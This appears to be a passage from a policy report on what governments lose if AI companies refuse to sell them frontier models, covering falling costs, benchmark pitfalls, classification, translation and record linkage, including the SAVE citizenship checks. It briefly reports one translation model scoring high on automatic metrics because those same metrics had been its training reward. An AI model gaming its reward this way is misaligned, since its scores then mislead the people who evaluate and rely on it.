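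### What falling prices imply

The cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. At those prices, a million questions would have cost $300,000 with o3 and $400 with Luna.

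The rate was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for maths. It also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because a company can charge a premium until competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The direction is clear, but 13-fold is an average over a few kinds of test, and Roodman and Bye caution against treating it as exact.

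For governments, falling costs mainly affect tasks that a model can already do but that are too expensive to run on everything. A task that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in about 11 months at the average rate, or about 18 months at the slower rate. The clearest example is surveillance programmes that read very large numbers of messages.

Falling prices don't mean that more companies will sell, though. GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model, and OpenAI decides who may use it. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they look, because frontier companies' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. If a company refuses to sell, the government loses access to those cheap models as well as the expensive ones, unless another company offers something similar. And if no model clears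 the bar today, a cheaper model with the same performance won't clear it either.

### Errors that distort the margin

The most common mistake is to use a general index instead of testing the task itself, which can make the frontier model's lead look larger or smaller than it is. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt per task. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, Mantell and Stewart report, but the open-weight models struggled even with those, which no one would have expected from a gap of a few points on an index.

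In a follow-up test in November, none of six models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. A refusal would therefore have made no difference to an agency with an equally strict standard.

The index tends to exaggerate the frontier model's lead on routine work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that a single fixed set of tests misleads anyone who compares models over several years. Researchers lose interest in a test once every good model passes it, because it no longer distinguishes between them. Yet an old test may resemble an agency's filing or form-reading more closely than a new one full of hard mathematics.

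Putting too little effort into the cheaper model also inflates the frontier model's lead. Testers often write instructions that suit the strongest model, reuse them for the others and attribute the difference to the models. In the Singapore government's tests of building-rule programs, a tester who tried the open-weight model only with the simpler scaffolds would have measured a gap behind GPT-5.5 at least ten times too large. Equal effort means giving each model a similar amount of engineering time, even if the instructions end up different. Mozilla also cites a test of command-line work that ran every model through the same software. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 and about four points behind the newer Opus 4.8, at less than a fifth of Opus 4.8's cost per test.

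Testers can also make the margin look too small by doing the hard part for the models. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a cheap model can investigate a smuggling ring. If the agency gives the models the three phone calls that solved the case and asks what they mean, the cheap model may do as well as the frontier one. In the real job, somebody first has to find those three calls among ten thousand. The same problem arises when a tester shows a model the faulty piece of a program and asks whether it contains a security flaw. The test has to include the search unless another tool or a person will do it in practice.

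Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, as Epoch AI notes, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows. This matters for a refusal only if the government would otherwise have had the unreleased model. The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly deployed Anthropic's Mythos while the company was restricting access to it. An agency with that kind of access should measure the margin from the model it would have received, not from the best one on sale to the public.

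Models are usually priced per token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes, but an agency needs to know the cost of a finished job. A model with a lower token price may cost more per job if it uses more tokens, needs more attempts or leaves more for people to correct. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates the cost of finding a genuine software flaw by adding the cost of running the model to the cost of checking its output, then dividing by the number of genuine findings.

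The same calculation works for other jobs. Suppose a strong model costs 50 cents an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, a cheap one costs 5 cents and succeeds 60% of the time, and the agency retries each failed attempt until it works.

| | Strong model | Cheap model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Attempts that succeed | 90% | 60% |
| Cost per finished job if a person checks each attempt for $10 | $11.67 | $16.75 |
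| Cost per finished job if software checks each attempt for 1 cent | $0.57 | $0.10 |

When staff check the results, the model that is ten times cheaper per attempt makes the finished job 44% more expensive, because they spend so much time on its failures. When software can check the results, as with arithmetic or code with tests, the cheap model costs less than a fifth as much as the expensive one. If the agency doesn't check at all, the cheap model costs 5 cents a job and gets four jobs in ten wrong.

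## Sorting documents and translating

An office that handles thousands of documents classifies them, for example by deciding whether a tip concerns fraud or smuggling. It also ranks them so that staff read the most relevant first, extracts details such as names and addresses, and summarises large batches. If nobody in the office reads the language, somebody has to translate the documents first. Classification is the easiest of these jobs to evaluate, because researchers can check each label against the correct one.

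### Training a small model or prompting a large one

A classifier is a program that can only choose among fixed labels. Engineers usually build one on an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Staff label hundreds or thousands of example documents, and training adjusts the encoder until its numbers predict the right label. BERT's standard version has 110 million parameters and runs on an ordinary computer. It reads only about 400 words at once, it can't explain a decision, and the office has to retrain it whenever the labels change.

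A small language model, such as one with 3 billion parameters, can learn the same job from the same kind of examples. Engineers often fine-tune such a model with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. One AI chip is usually enough for this.

A frontier model can label documents without further training. An official describes the labels in plain language, perhaps with a few examples, and the model writes the label for each document. To add a category, the official rewrites the instructions. This helps an agency whose categories change quickly, like the one that had to identify grants that conflicted with the president's orders on diversity programmes.

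As with written code, the up-front cost of training a classifier pays off only on large jobs. Suppose staff label 2,000 examples at two minutes each, which costs about $3,300 at $50 an hour. If a prompted model costs one cent per document and a classifier costs 0.05 cents, the labelling pays for itself after about 350,000 documents. An agency with 20,000 public comments would do better to prompt a model, although it needs several hundred labelled documents for testing with either approach.

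### Small models often match large ones at classifying

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared BERT-type classifiers with prompted large language models on problems with fixed labels. The classifiers were about as accurate, often more so, and 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster.

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tests a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's best public model when the Pentagon's deadline expired. On two sets of texts, a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat it by 3.7 and 3.3 points, even when Claude's instructions included five worked examples. Three GPT-5 models did no better than Claude. Asking the models to reason before answering usually lowered their scores. The test sets had only 400 and 533 texts, so the first gap is about 15 texts and could be partly due to chance.

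*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a user's question to a search system was too ambiguous to answer. A small model, Granite 4.1 3B, got 64.8% right with only instructions and 96.6% after fine-tuning. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, got 79.4% with only instructions.

| Task | Small trained model | Prompted large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling texts, first set (F1) | 86.0 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 82.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
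| Labelling texts, second set (F1) | 78.5 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 75.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Spotting ambiguous questions (accuracy) | 96.6 (Granite 4.1 3B) | 79.4 (GPT-4o) |
| Spotting anxiety in social media posts (F1) | 83.1 (a BERT-type classifier) | 84.6 (best frontier model tested) |

Comparisons like these favour trained models in one respect. The same people usually label both the training examples and the test, so a trained model learns their habits, including their mistakes, while a prompted model hasn't been trained on their decisions. This is useful to an office that wants software to decide as its own staff do, but it doesn't mean that the small model understands the texts better.

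The anxiety test in *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) suggests that classifiers may rely on telltale keywords. When the researchers deleted these from the posts, the F1 score of the best BERT-type classifier fell from 83 to 70. On a contested task, opponents will avoid such words themselves. People committing fraud, unlike those reporting it, have a reason not to use the word. The outcome also depended on which frontier model the researchers picked. A fine-tuned small language model narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, but beating one expensive model is weak evidence that it would beat the others.

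Prompted models do best when the labels have their everyday meaning. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models took first place more often than a fine-tuned BERT-type model. They did well at telling positive texts from negative ones, which a capable model can do without examples. The fine-tuned model beat most of them at identifying genre or topic. Many government categories are more like genre than sentiment. You can't tell from the label "priority 2" which tips a particular field office puts there, so a model needs either a long explanation or plenty of examples.

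An agency can also combine a small classifier with a larger model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) sorted free-text survey answers with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and passed an answer to GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence in its label was below 50%. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% and cost 4.4% as much as sending everything to GPT-3.5. Because RoBERTa costs almost nothing to run, GPT-3.5 probably handled about 4.4% of the answers. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 comments that lost the larger model would have around 4,400 to sort by hand, which would take about 150 hours at two minutes each.

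An agency therefore loses little on ordinary classification if a company refuses to supply a frontier model. Losing access is harder for an agency that has always prompted a frontier model and has no examples labelled by its staff. If it kept the documents and the labels the model gave them, staff can correct a sample and train a small model on the result. In the meantime, they can give an open-weight model the same instructions.

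### Ranking files for a court or a records request

A government lawyer answering a lawsuit, or an official answering a freedom of information request, has to find the relevant documents in a large collection. Since the early 2010s, lawyers have often used classifiers for this. Reviewers label a first batch, the classifier ranks the rest, and the reviewers read from the top of the list. Their decisions retrain the classifier as they go, and they stop when they find hardly any new relevant documents. A language model can shorten the initial labelling stage because it can score documents against the request before anyone has labelled one. It may also find documents that use none of the expected words, such as emails that refer to a deal by a nickname.

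Reviewers can check a cheap model's work without a better model to compare it with. Suppose the software has set aside 900,000 documents as irrelevant. If reviewers read 5,400 of these at random and find nothing relevant, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 500 relevant documents remain. The check takes 180 hours at two minutes per document. If the sample contains more relevant documents than the agency can accept, the reviewers read further down the ranked list. A weaker model then requires more reading, but the search can still reach the same standard.

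An older model can probably search well enough to meet the courts' test of reasonable effort. Deciding what to withhold from a released file is riskier, because an agency can release a missed document later but can't take back an informant's name. People usually make that decision page by page, and better software mainly saves them time.

### Extracting details and writing summaries

Agencies have been willing to use old models for document work, including ICE's résumé screener and the Veterans Affairs contract tool, which an engineer built for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The contract tool's false values were extraction errors that people could have caught without a better model. Anyone who sorted the list by price would have noticed more than a thousand contracts with the same $34 million value, even without the public databases.

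The tool also made errors about which services hospitals could do without. A better model might have made these harder to spot, because it would have lacked the same facts but given more convincing reasons. Cheap models are suited to extraction when the agency can check the results against a second source. When it can't, as with an address that appears only in one handwritten warrant, the agency has to pay for a better model or for a person to look.

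Summaries are harder to score than labels. A summary can read well, contain no false sentence and still leave out the most important point. The British government's Consult tool partly avoids this problem because it sorts consultation replies into topics that it writes itself, so officials can count how many people raised each objection and check a sample. Consult already matches human reviewers at the sorting, which is ordinary classification, so a better model would have little room to show an improvement. Writing the topics takes more judgement, but the tool does it once per consultation, and the list is only a few pages long, so an official can read and correct it in an hour.

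A free-form summary has neither safeguard. An agency that needs summaries for a serious decision may find that every model falls short, as Epoch AI did with its own office work, and that people have to read the originals.

### How people and machines judge translations

A text can have many good translations, so nobody can grade a translation against an answer key. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators in the main annual contest read the original beside the translation, mark the passages that contain errors, and then give a score from 0 to 100. For two language pairs in 2025, the annotators used a stricter scheme in which each error subtracts points according to its type and severity.

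Human judging is slow, so developers also use automatic scores. Older metrics estimate quality with small models trained on past human ratings, or measure overlap with a reference translation. Newer ones use scores from a large language model. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested both kinds against the 2025 human scores. For each target language, Chinese and Russian, they took about 200 English texts and used every metric to rank eight translations of each text.

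The older metrics picked the best translation about as often as random guessing would. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the human ranking and 0 means none, the best older metric scored 5 for Chinese and 9 for Russian, while the best language-model judges scored 23 and 31. Good modern translations are so similar that the older metrics can't distinguish them, and even the language-model judges' rankings often differ from people's.

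Human scorers also disagree with each other. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the technical report on Tencent's newest translation models, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations, and their scores for one translation typically varied by about 16 points out of 100. After the 2025 contest, a researcher rescored 40 documents that the systems had translated into Serbian. Claude 4's score dropped from 86 to 63, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 89 to 87. Some of the original annotators had marked every word as an error because a system used the Latin alphabet instead of the Cyrillic one. Small gaps between good systems therefore mean little, and an agency that cares about them should have its own linguists score its own documents.

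### Major languages

In 2025 the organisers evaluated 60 systems, and people judged the leading ones in 16 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of them. The best open-weight entrant was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small translation model from Tencent. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but fell behind the top systems when people judged it. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this was because Tencent had used automatic metrics as the reward during training, so the model had learned to score well on the same kind of metric used in the automatic ranking.

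| From and into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech into Ukrainian | 92.9 | 91.8 | 90.1 |
| English into Chinese | 83.8 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| English into Russian | 83.4 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| English into Japanese | 85.8 | 79.9 | 89.2 |
| English into Estonian | 78.8 | 70.3 | 83.1 |
| English into Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| English into Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 3.2 | 78.5 |
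| English into Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 1.7 | 92.6 |
| English into Maasai | 9.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

Different annotators judged each language pair, so scores are comparable only within a row. Annotators scored nine pairs of larger languages out of 100, including five pairs that are not in the table. Across these nine pairs, Gemini scored less than two points higher than the small model on average. The small model also scored higher than the human translator in most of them. Professionals produced the human translations, but these were checked less than a sworn court translation or a published book, so they are a reasonable standard for everyday work but not for a treaty or a criminal trial.

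None of the 2025 pairs has English as the target language. An American agency reading seized letters or foreign newspapers needs translation into English, which most language models write better than any other language, so the gaps in the table probably overstate what such an agency would lose. They apply more directly to an agency that translates its own notices and forms into other languages.

Standard tests now barely separate translation systems in the largest languages. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 22 systems on FLORES-200, a public set of sentences in some 200 languages, and the systems' scores for Chinese and English fell within eight points of each other. They then built a harder test from finance, medicine, law and science to separate the systems. Translation of everyday Chinese looks saturated, but an agency translating patent claims or medical records should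 test systems on those documents.

The November 2026 figures in *Hy-MT3* put open-weight models level with closed ones. Tencent ran the tests and AI models scored them, so the figures deserve less trust than human judgements. One of the two judges for Tencent's main score was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also ranked first. The table uses the second score, judged by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which was not one of the models tested. The middle column covers 64 languages with relatively little training text, paired with English. The right-hand column covers translation between Mandarin and five languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur.

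| Model | WMT26 contest texts | 64 lower-resource languages | Languages of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 81.3 | 90.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 81.7 | 88.1 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 83.0 | 89.4 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 83.5 | 89.4 | 67.9 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | 81.1 | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion parameters | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 |

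The larger Hy-MT3 model is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro but stays within a few points of the best closed models. General-purpose models of similar size do worse. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) automatically ranked the systems in the 2026 contest and consistently placed OpenAI's GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models such as GPT OSS 20B near the bottom. An agency that loses access to a frontier model should therefore look for an open-weight model trained for translation, or a large general-purpose one, rather than download whichever small model is popular.

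People who corrected a machine's draft did best in that ranking, placing first or second in every language pair they entered, while people translating from scratch finished in the middle of the field. The software may simply score polished text higher. An agency with a few linguists could still have them correct machine drafts, since a good editor can make up for much of the difference between two drafting models.

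The averages understate how much the remaining errors matter. In 5,000 real-world texts, the previous version of Tencent's larger model made at least one accuracy error in 56% and left something out or added something in 21%. Tencent reports that Hy-MT3 cut the share of texts with mistranslations by 43% and the share with omissions or additions by 74%. About a third of the texts would then still contain a mistake, and roughly one in 18 would have something missing or invented. An official who can't read the original won't notice a missing sentence. This hardly matters when skimming newspapers, but it may well matter when reading a witness statement.

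### Dialects, rare languages and poor recordings

In the 2025 human scores, the small model's gap behind Gemini grew to 8.5 points in Estonian and 14 in Icelandic, and the model failed completely in Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers, when the annotators expected the dialect people speak in Cairo. An agency that looked only at Shy-hunyuan-MT would conclude that it needed a frontier model for these languages.

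Other open-weight models narrow the gap. In Egyptian Arabic, Cohere's Command A, whose weights are free to download for non-commercial use, scored 74.0, ahead of Gemini and behind only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 77.0, and the human translator. In Bhojpuri, the best results from well-known open-weight models were 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 76.4 for Llama 4 Maverick, about 18 points behind Gemini. If Google had refused to supply an agency that depended on Bhojpuri in 2025, the agency's translations would have been noticeably worse, though staff could still have got the gist of most texts.

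Developers can close gaps of this kind quickly when they choose to. Hy-MT2, which Tencent also released in 2026, scored 67 on the 64 lower-resource languages in the table. Hy-MT3 scored 87 after Tencent trained it on more languages. A government can pay for such training itself if it has enough translated text, but it can't do much for a language with almost no written material. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, every system in the 2025 contest scored below 10, and several produced Swahili instead. The human translator also scored below 10, which casts doubt on the judging. Still, no model was usable, so a refusal makes no difference for Maasai.

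Translations of slang and deliberate misspelling are hard to assess because the scoring breaks down. One test set in the 2025 contest used Reddit posts full of typos, abbreviations and stretched words such as "mooooorreeee". Systems handled these very differently, and the automatic metric rewarded some for copying the stretched word without translating it. In earlier years the larger closed models handled some of this material better. Frontier models may therefore still be better at translating chat messages, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. If the people writing the messages also want to confuse outsiders, the task becomes contested, and no public test measures it.

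Recorded speech was the hardest kind of text to translate in the 2025 contest. The organisers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube and transcribed them with Whisper, an open-weight speech model from OpenAI. Whisper sometimes invented words or left out punctuation, and it almost never punctuated Japanese. Contestants received the uncorrected transcripts and could also use the recordings. A model that translates only from the transcript can't recover a wrongly transcribed word unless it can infer it from the rest of the sentence. The organisers also kept only the tenth of the clips that looked hardest, so routine recordings should be easier to translate.

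Anyone can run Whisper on their own computers, so no company can take transcription away altogether. A frontier model could still help by guessing the intended word from context or by listening to the recording directly, which not every language model can do. The WMT26 contest (2026) again gave contestants error-prone transcripts with the original video, and had people judge the translations against the video alone. For a bad phone line or several people talking at once, an agency should test substitutes on its own recordings, because results on YouTube clips are a poor guide to performance on a wiretap.

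### Long files, connections between documents, and facts from memory

In most tests so far, a model gets one short text and has to give one answer, but case files can run to thousands of pages. A BERT-type classifier has to read them in pieces of 400 words, and the DOGE tool read only the start of each contract. Splitting a file works if the answer is in one place, as a contract's value is, but fails if a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a clause on page 90. Many open-weight models can now read hundreds of pages at once, but models tend to make more mistakes as the input grows, so an agency should test them on its longest files.

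Connecting documents is harder still. A classifier sees one document at a time, so it can't detect that a witness gave different dates in two interviews. Software could compare every document with every other, but 10,000 documents make about 50 million pairs, which would cost $50,000 at a tenth of a cent per pair. Agencies avoid this cost by having a cheap model extract names, dates and places from each document, then comparing only documents that share one. This works if the agency knows in advance which details will matter. Investigators gain most from a frontier model when they don't know what they are looking for, and this is also the kind of document work where a refusal is most likely to hurt.

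Answering factual questions without a source document is a separate problem, because the model has to rely on what it learned in training. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested four open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, on official statistics such as the number of AI patents from a given country in a given year. Of their 35,880 answers, only 27.4% were within 10% of the true figure, and Hung classed 71.8% as confident fabrications. The models answered that they didn't know less than 0.1% of the time.

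The study defines "fabrication" broadly. If the true number of publications was 15,000 and the model answered 12,000, Hung counted that as a fabrication, although the model might have recalled the figure imprecisely. Accuracy also depended heavily on the question. The models did best on regulation, with 42% of answers correct, partly because one of the questions was whether a country had published an AI strategy. On the computing power and size of countries' AI models, only 1.8% of answers were correct. The best model, Mistral Large 3, fabricated 61% of its answers and Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 85%, so the choice of open-weight model matters a good deal.

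Hung tested no closed models, so that others could repeat the experiment on fixed versions. The study therefore does not estimate how much better a frontier model would do. All four models date from 2025. A newer or larger model may recall more facts and may more often answer that it doesn't know, but it is unlikely to have memorized every country's patent count for 2013.

Agencies can mostly avoid the question. They have the statistics or can download them, and software can search the records and give the model the right table before it answers. The model then only has to read a number off a page, which cheap models do well. The small Granite model trained to spot ambiguous questions was built for this kind of system, so that it would ask the user which country or year they meant before searching. An official who types the same question into a chatbot with no access to the records gets a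 number whether the model remembers it or makes it up, and can't tell which.

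## Linking records about people across databases

Record linkage means working out which entries in different databases concern the same person. It is easy when every database has the same reliable ID number for each person, because software only has to look the number up. When one database lacks that number, the agency has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which people may misspell, change or have in common with other people.

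A government can learn much more from linked files than from separate ones. A tax file gives a person's employer and income, a benefits file gives the household, an immigration file gives the country of birth, and a commercial file may add phone numbers and old addresses. An official who can join them can, for example, list every foreign-born voter in a county who claims a benefit, although nobody collected such a list. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of Homeland Security, already has a store of this kind. Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* describes a "data lake" that holds millions of Americans' Social Security numbers, along with biometric, tax, employment and medical records.

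### How the standard method works

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the method that most linkage software still follows. The software compares two records field by field and decides whether they describe the same person, describe different people, or contain too little evidence to tell. The user chooses in advance how many errors to accept.

Each field has two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is a little below 1 because clerks make typing errors and people change their names. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds a weight of log2(m/u) to the pair's score, measured in bits, and each bit doubles the odds of a match. A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative.

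Suppose two files each list the same 10 million people. There are 100 trillion possible pairs and only 10 million true ones, so the odds that a random pair is a match are 1 in 10 million, or about −23.3 bits. The fields have these invented but plausible values:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 9.9 bits |
| First name | 0.95 | 0.005 | 7.6 bits |
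| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 14.6 bits |

If the first name, surname and birth date all agree, the weights add up to about 32 bits. Subtracting 23.3 leaves nearly 9 bits, which means odds of about 440 to 1 and a match probability of 99.8%. Without the birth date, the score falls to about −5.8 bits and the probability to 1.8%. Each person in the first file shares a first name and surname with about 50 strangers in the second file, but only one person in 500 also shares a birth date with one of those strangers.

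An agency that linked every pair of records with three matching fields would make about 8.75 million correct links and 20,000 wrong ones. It would miss the other 1.25 million people because at least one of their fields disagrees. Suppose Maria Lopez marries and becomes Maria Chen. Her first name and birth date still agree, but the probability that the two records are hers is only about 2%. A frontier model given the same three fields could do little better, because they don't show whether she married. Another useful field would help more than a better model. For example, if postcodes agree for 80% of true matches and one in 10,000 strangers, a matching postcode could add 13 bits of evidence and raise the probability to 99.5%.

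### When the weights mislead

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, meaning that agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely, whether the records belong to different people or to the same person. Real names and dates are not independent, because parents favour particular first names in particular decades, and families from the same country often share both surnames and first names. If these patterns made chance agreement on all three fields four times as common, the 20,000 wrong links would become 80,000.

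Twins are a worse case because they share a surname, a birth date and often a postcode. With the values above, the method would subtract 4.3 bits for their different first names and still give a 99.9% probability that they are one person.

Average weights also mislead when a name is very common. Two records that share a rare surname are much more likely to belong to one person than two that share a common one. If one person in 100 has the surname and one in 50 has the first name, a pair that agrees on all three fields has only about a 92% chance of being a match. *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* (Winkler, 2000), a US Census Bureau report, extends a technique that adjusts for how common a name is. Without this adjustment, software makes most of its mistakes about people with common names, including people in some immigrant communities that have only a few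 surnames.

### Free software on ordinary computers

The UK Ministry of Justice built Splink, a free program that applies the Fellegi-Sunter method to large files. According to the ministry's *Splink Master Record*, the team had first tried the existing free packages and found that none could handle the tens or hundreds of millions of records that governments hold. The ministry had been linking files for its analysts with fixed rules, and the analysts sometimes waited up to a year for the result.

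Splink links a million records on a laptop in around a minute and can link more than 100 million on rented cloud computers, according to its PyPI download page, *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*. For comparison, the United States has about 170 million registered voters. Splink adjusts for common names and lets users count near-misses, such as "Jon" and "John", as partial agreement.

Splink also needs no examples labelled by staff, because it can estimate m by expectation-maximisation. It starts with an initial value of m for each field, uses those values to calculate how likely each pair of records is to match, recalculates m from those likelihoods, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

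As with case documents, the software compares only records that share a detail, a shortcut called "blocking", rather than all 100 trillion pairs in the example. Comparing only records with the same birth date leaves about 4 billion pairs. A second pass, perhaps on surname and postcode, catches people with mistyped birth dates.

The Ministry of Justice (2026), describing its own system, reports that running Splink once is usually simple. The harder part is repeating the job every week across several datasets while keeping the results auditable and easy to restore after a fault. No company can withdraw Splink from an agency that already has it.

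### Language models on messy records

Many records are messier than the three fields in the example. One clerk types "Wm. O'Neil, Flat 2", another types "Oneill, William", and a third puts the whole entry in a notes field. A language model can read all of these without hand-written rules.

Researchers have tried three designs for matching records. One turns each record separately into a list of numbers and compares the lists, which is fast. A cross-encoder processes both records together and gives a match score. A generative matcher does the same but gives its answer as text, usually "yes" or "no". *CaRL-EM* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that prompted language models, without any training on labelled pairs, often match the accuracy of models trained for the job. The trained models also tend to do badly on kinds of data they haven't seen. An agency therefore gains most from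 a language model when it links a new kind of file and has no labelled pairs.

These results are weak evidence on whether record linkage needs a frontier model. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) points out that researchers often compare a large generative model with a much smaller cross-encoder, such as Ditto (2020). If the large model does better, its size may be the reason, and a newer cross-encoder might perform equally well.

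The tests also differ from a government's task. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) uses six widely used public datasets, which cover products, publications and businesses rather than people. One pairs product listings from two online shops and has 1,028 matches and 8,547 non-matches, so about one pair in nine is a match. A matcher that wrongly accepts 1% of non-matches would make about 85 mistakes on that dataset and 40 million on the 4 billion pairs that share a birth date.

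The other obstacle is cost, because asking about pairs one at a time takes a separate call to the model for each pair. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives the model several records per call and asks it to group them. In a small worked example with at most four records per call, grouping took five calls, compared with seven when each call contained two pairs. The saving is useful but far too small to make a language model practical for every pair.

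If comparing one pair uses 200 tokens, a model priced at $1 per million tokens costs 0.02 cents a pair, and one priced at $10 per million costs 0.2 cents. The last row of the table covers only the people whom the three-field rule failed to link. Among them, about 1.3 million pairs agree on the birth date and one of the two names, and about 70% of those pairs are true matches.

| Pairs the model reads | Number of pairs | Cheap model | Expensive model |
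| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All possible pairs | 100 trillion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Pairs with the same birth date | 4 billion | $800,000 | $8 million |
| Unlinked people, same birth date and one name | 1.3 million | $260 | $2,600 |

It therefore makes sense to use Splink for the easy pairs and a language model only for the doubtful ones. Even the expensive model costs almost nothing for those pairs, while staff who spent a minute on each would need about 21,600 hours, or more than $1 million at $50 an hour. But a model can resolve a doubtful pair only if the records contain information that the simple comparison missed, such as a nickname, a swapped day and month, or a note that reads "formerly Lopez".

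### The expansion of SAVE

SAVE, Homeland Security's citizenship-checking system, became far more powerful in 2025 because the government gave it more data. It had been used to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. To look up a voter, an official needed the person's immigration number, which voter registration doesn't collect, and had to pay for each search. After an executive order in March 2025, USCIS connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states search by full or partial Social Security number and upload whole voter rolls. David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, said his team tested and launched the new version in two weeks, The Texas Tribune reported.

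By September 2026 the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The system first checks the citizenship entry in the Social Security file, and searches other databases if that entry doesn't show the person is a citizen. When the Social Security entry predates a person's naturalisation, SAVE may find the right person but read an outdated citizenship status.

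Some errors do come from a missing link between records. SAVE classed one voter as a noncitizen in October 2025 and as a citizen some weeks later, after the Department of Homeland Security had gained access to passport records. A USCIS official explained to Missouri that some of the most accurate citizenship information was in the department's own files, but SAVE couldn't search them without the immigration number, which it couldn't always find.

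Local officials and the two states have since found many citizens among the people SAVE flagged. For Missouri, the right-hand column shows how many people dropped off the list when the state revised it.

| Place | Voters flagged | Found to be citizens or dropped from the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, whole state | 2,724 | about 20% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 14% |
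| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 81% |

The Texas figures are minimums because they depend on voters answering a letter or on the state's driving licence agency having proof of citizenship, and some citizens may not have replied in time. Missouri's shares are probably higher because it revised its lists after new searches, which could clear people who had never replied. Missouri had also started with about 6,000 voters it already had reason to suspect.

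Texas ran about 18 million voters through SAVE, which wrongly flagged roughly one in 33,000. Even with that low error rate, about one flag in five was wrong, because so few noncitizens are on the rolls. SAVE did find real cases. Denton County's staff settled the status of 26 flagged voters, and 14 of them had stated on their forms that they weren't citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway.

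Officials defend SAVE as a first check. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that no system is completely accurate, and when reporters asked about suspending voters before checking the results, he called it a "good point". Brian Broderick of USCIS denied that the launch was reckless or untested. Kansas's secretary of state, Scott Schwab, who once doubted that noncitizen voting was a significant threat, called SAVE one of the most important tools states have, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026). The same article describes Anthony Nel, a Texan who had been a citizen for more than a decade when his county temporarily cancelled his registration while he waited for a new passport.

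### Searching without the right fields

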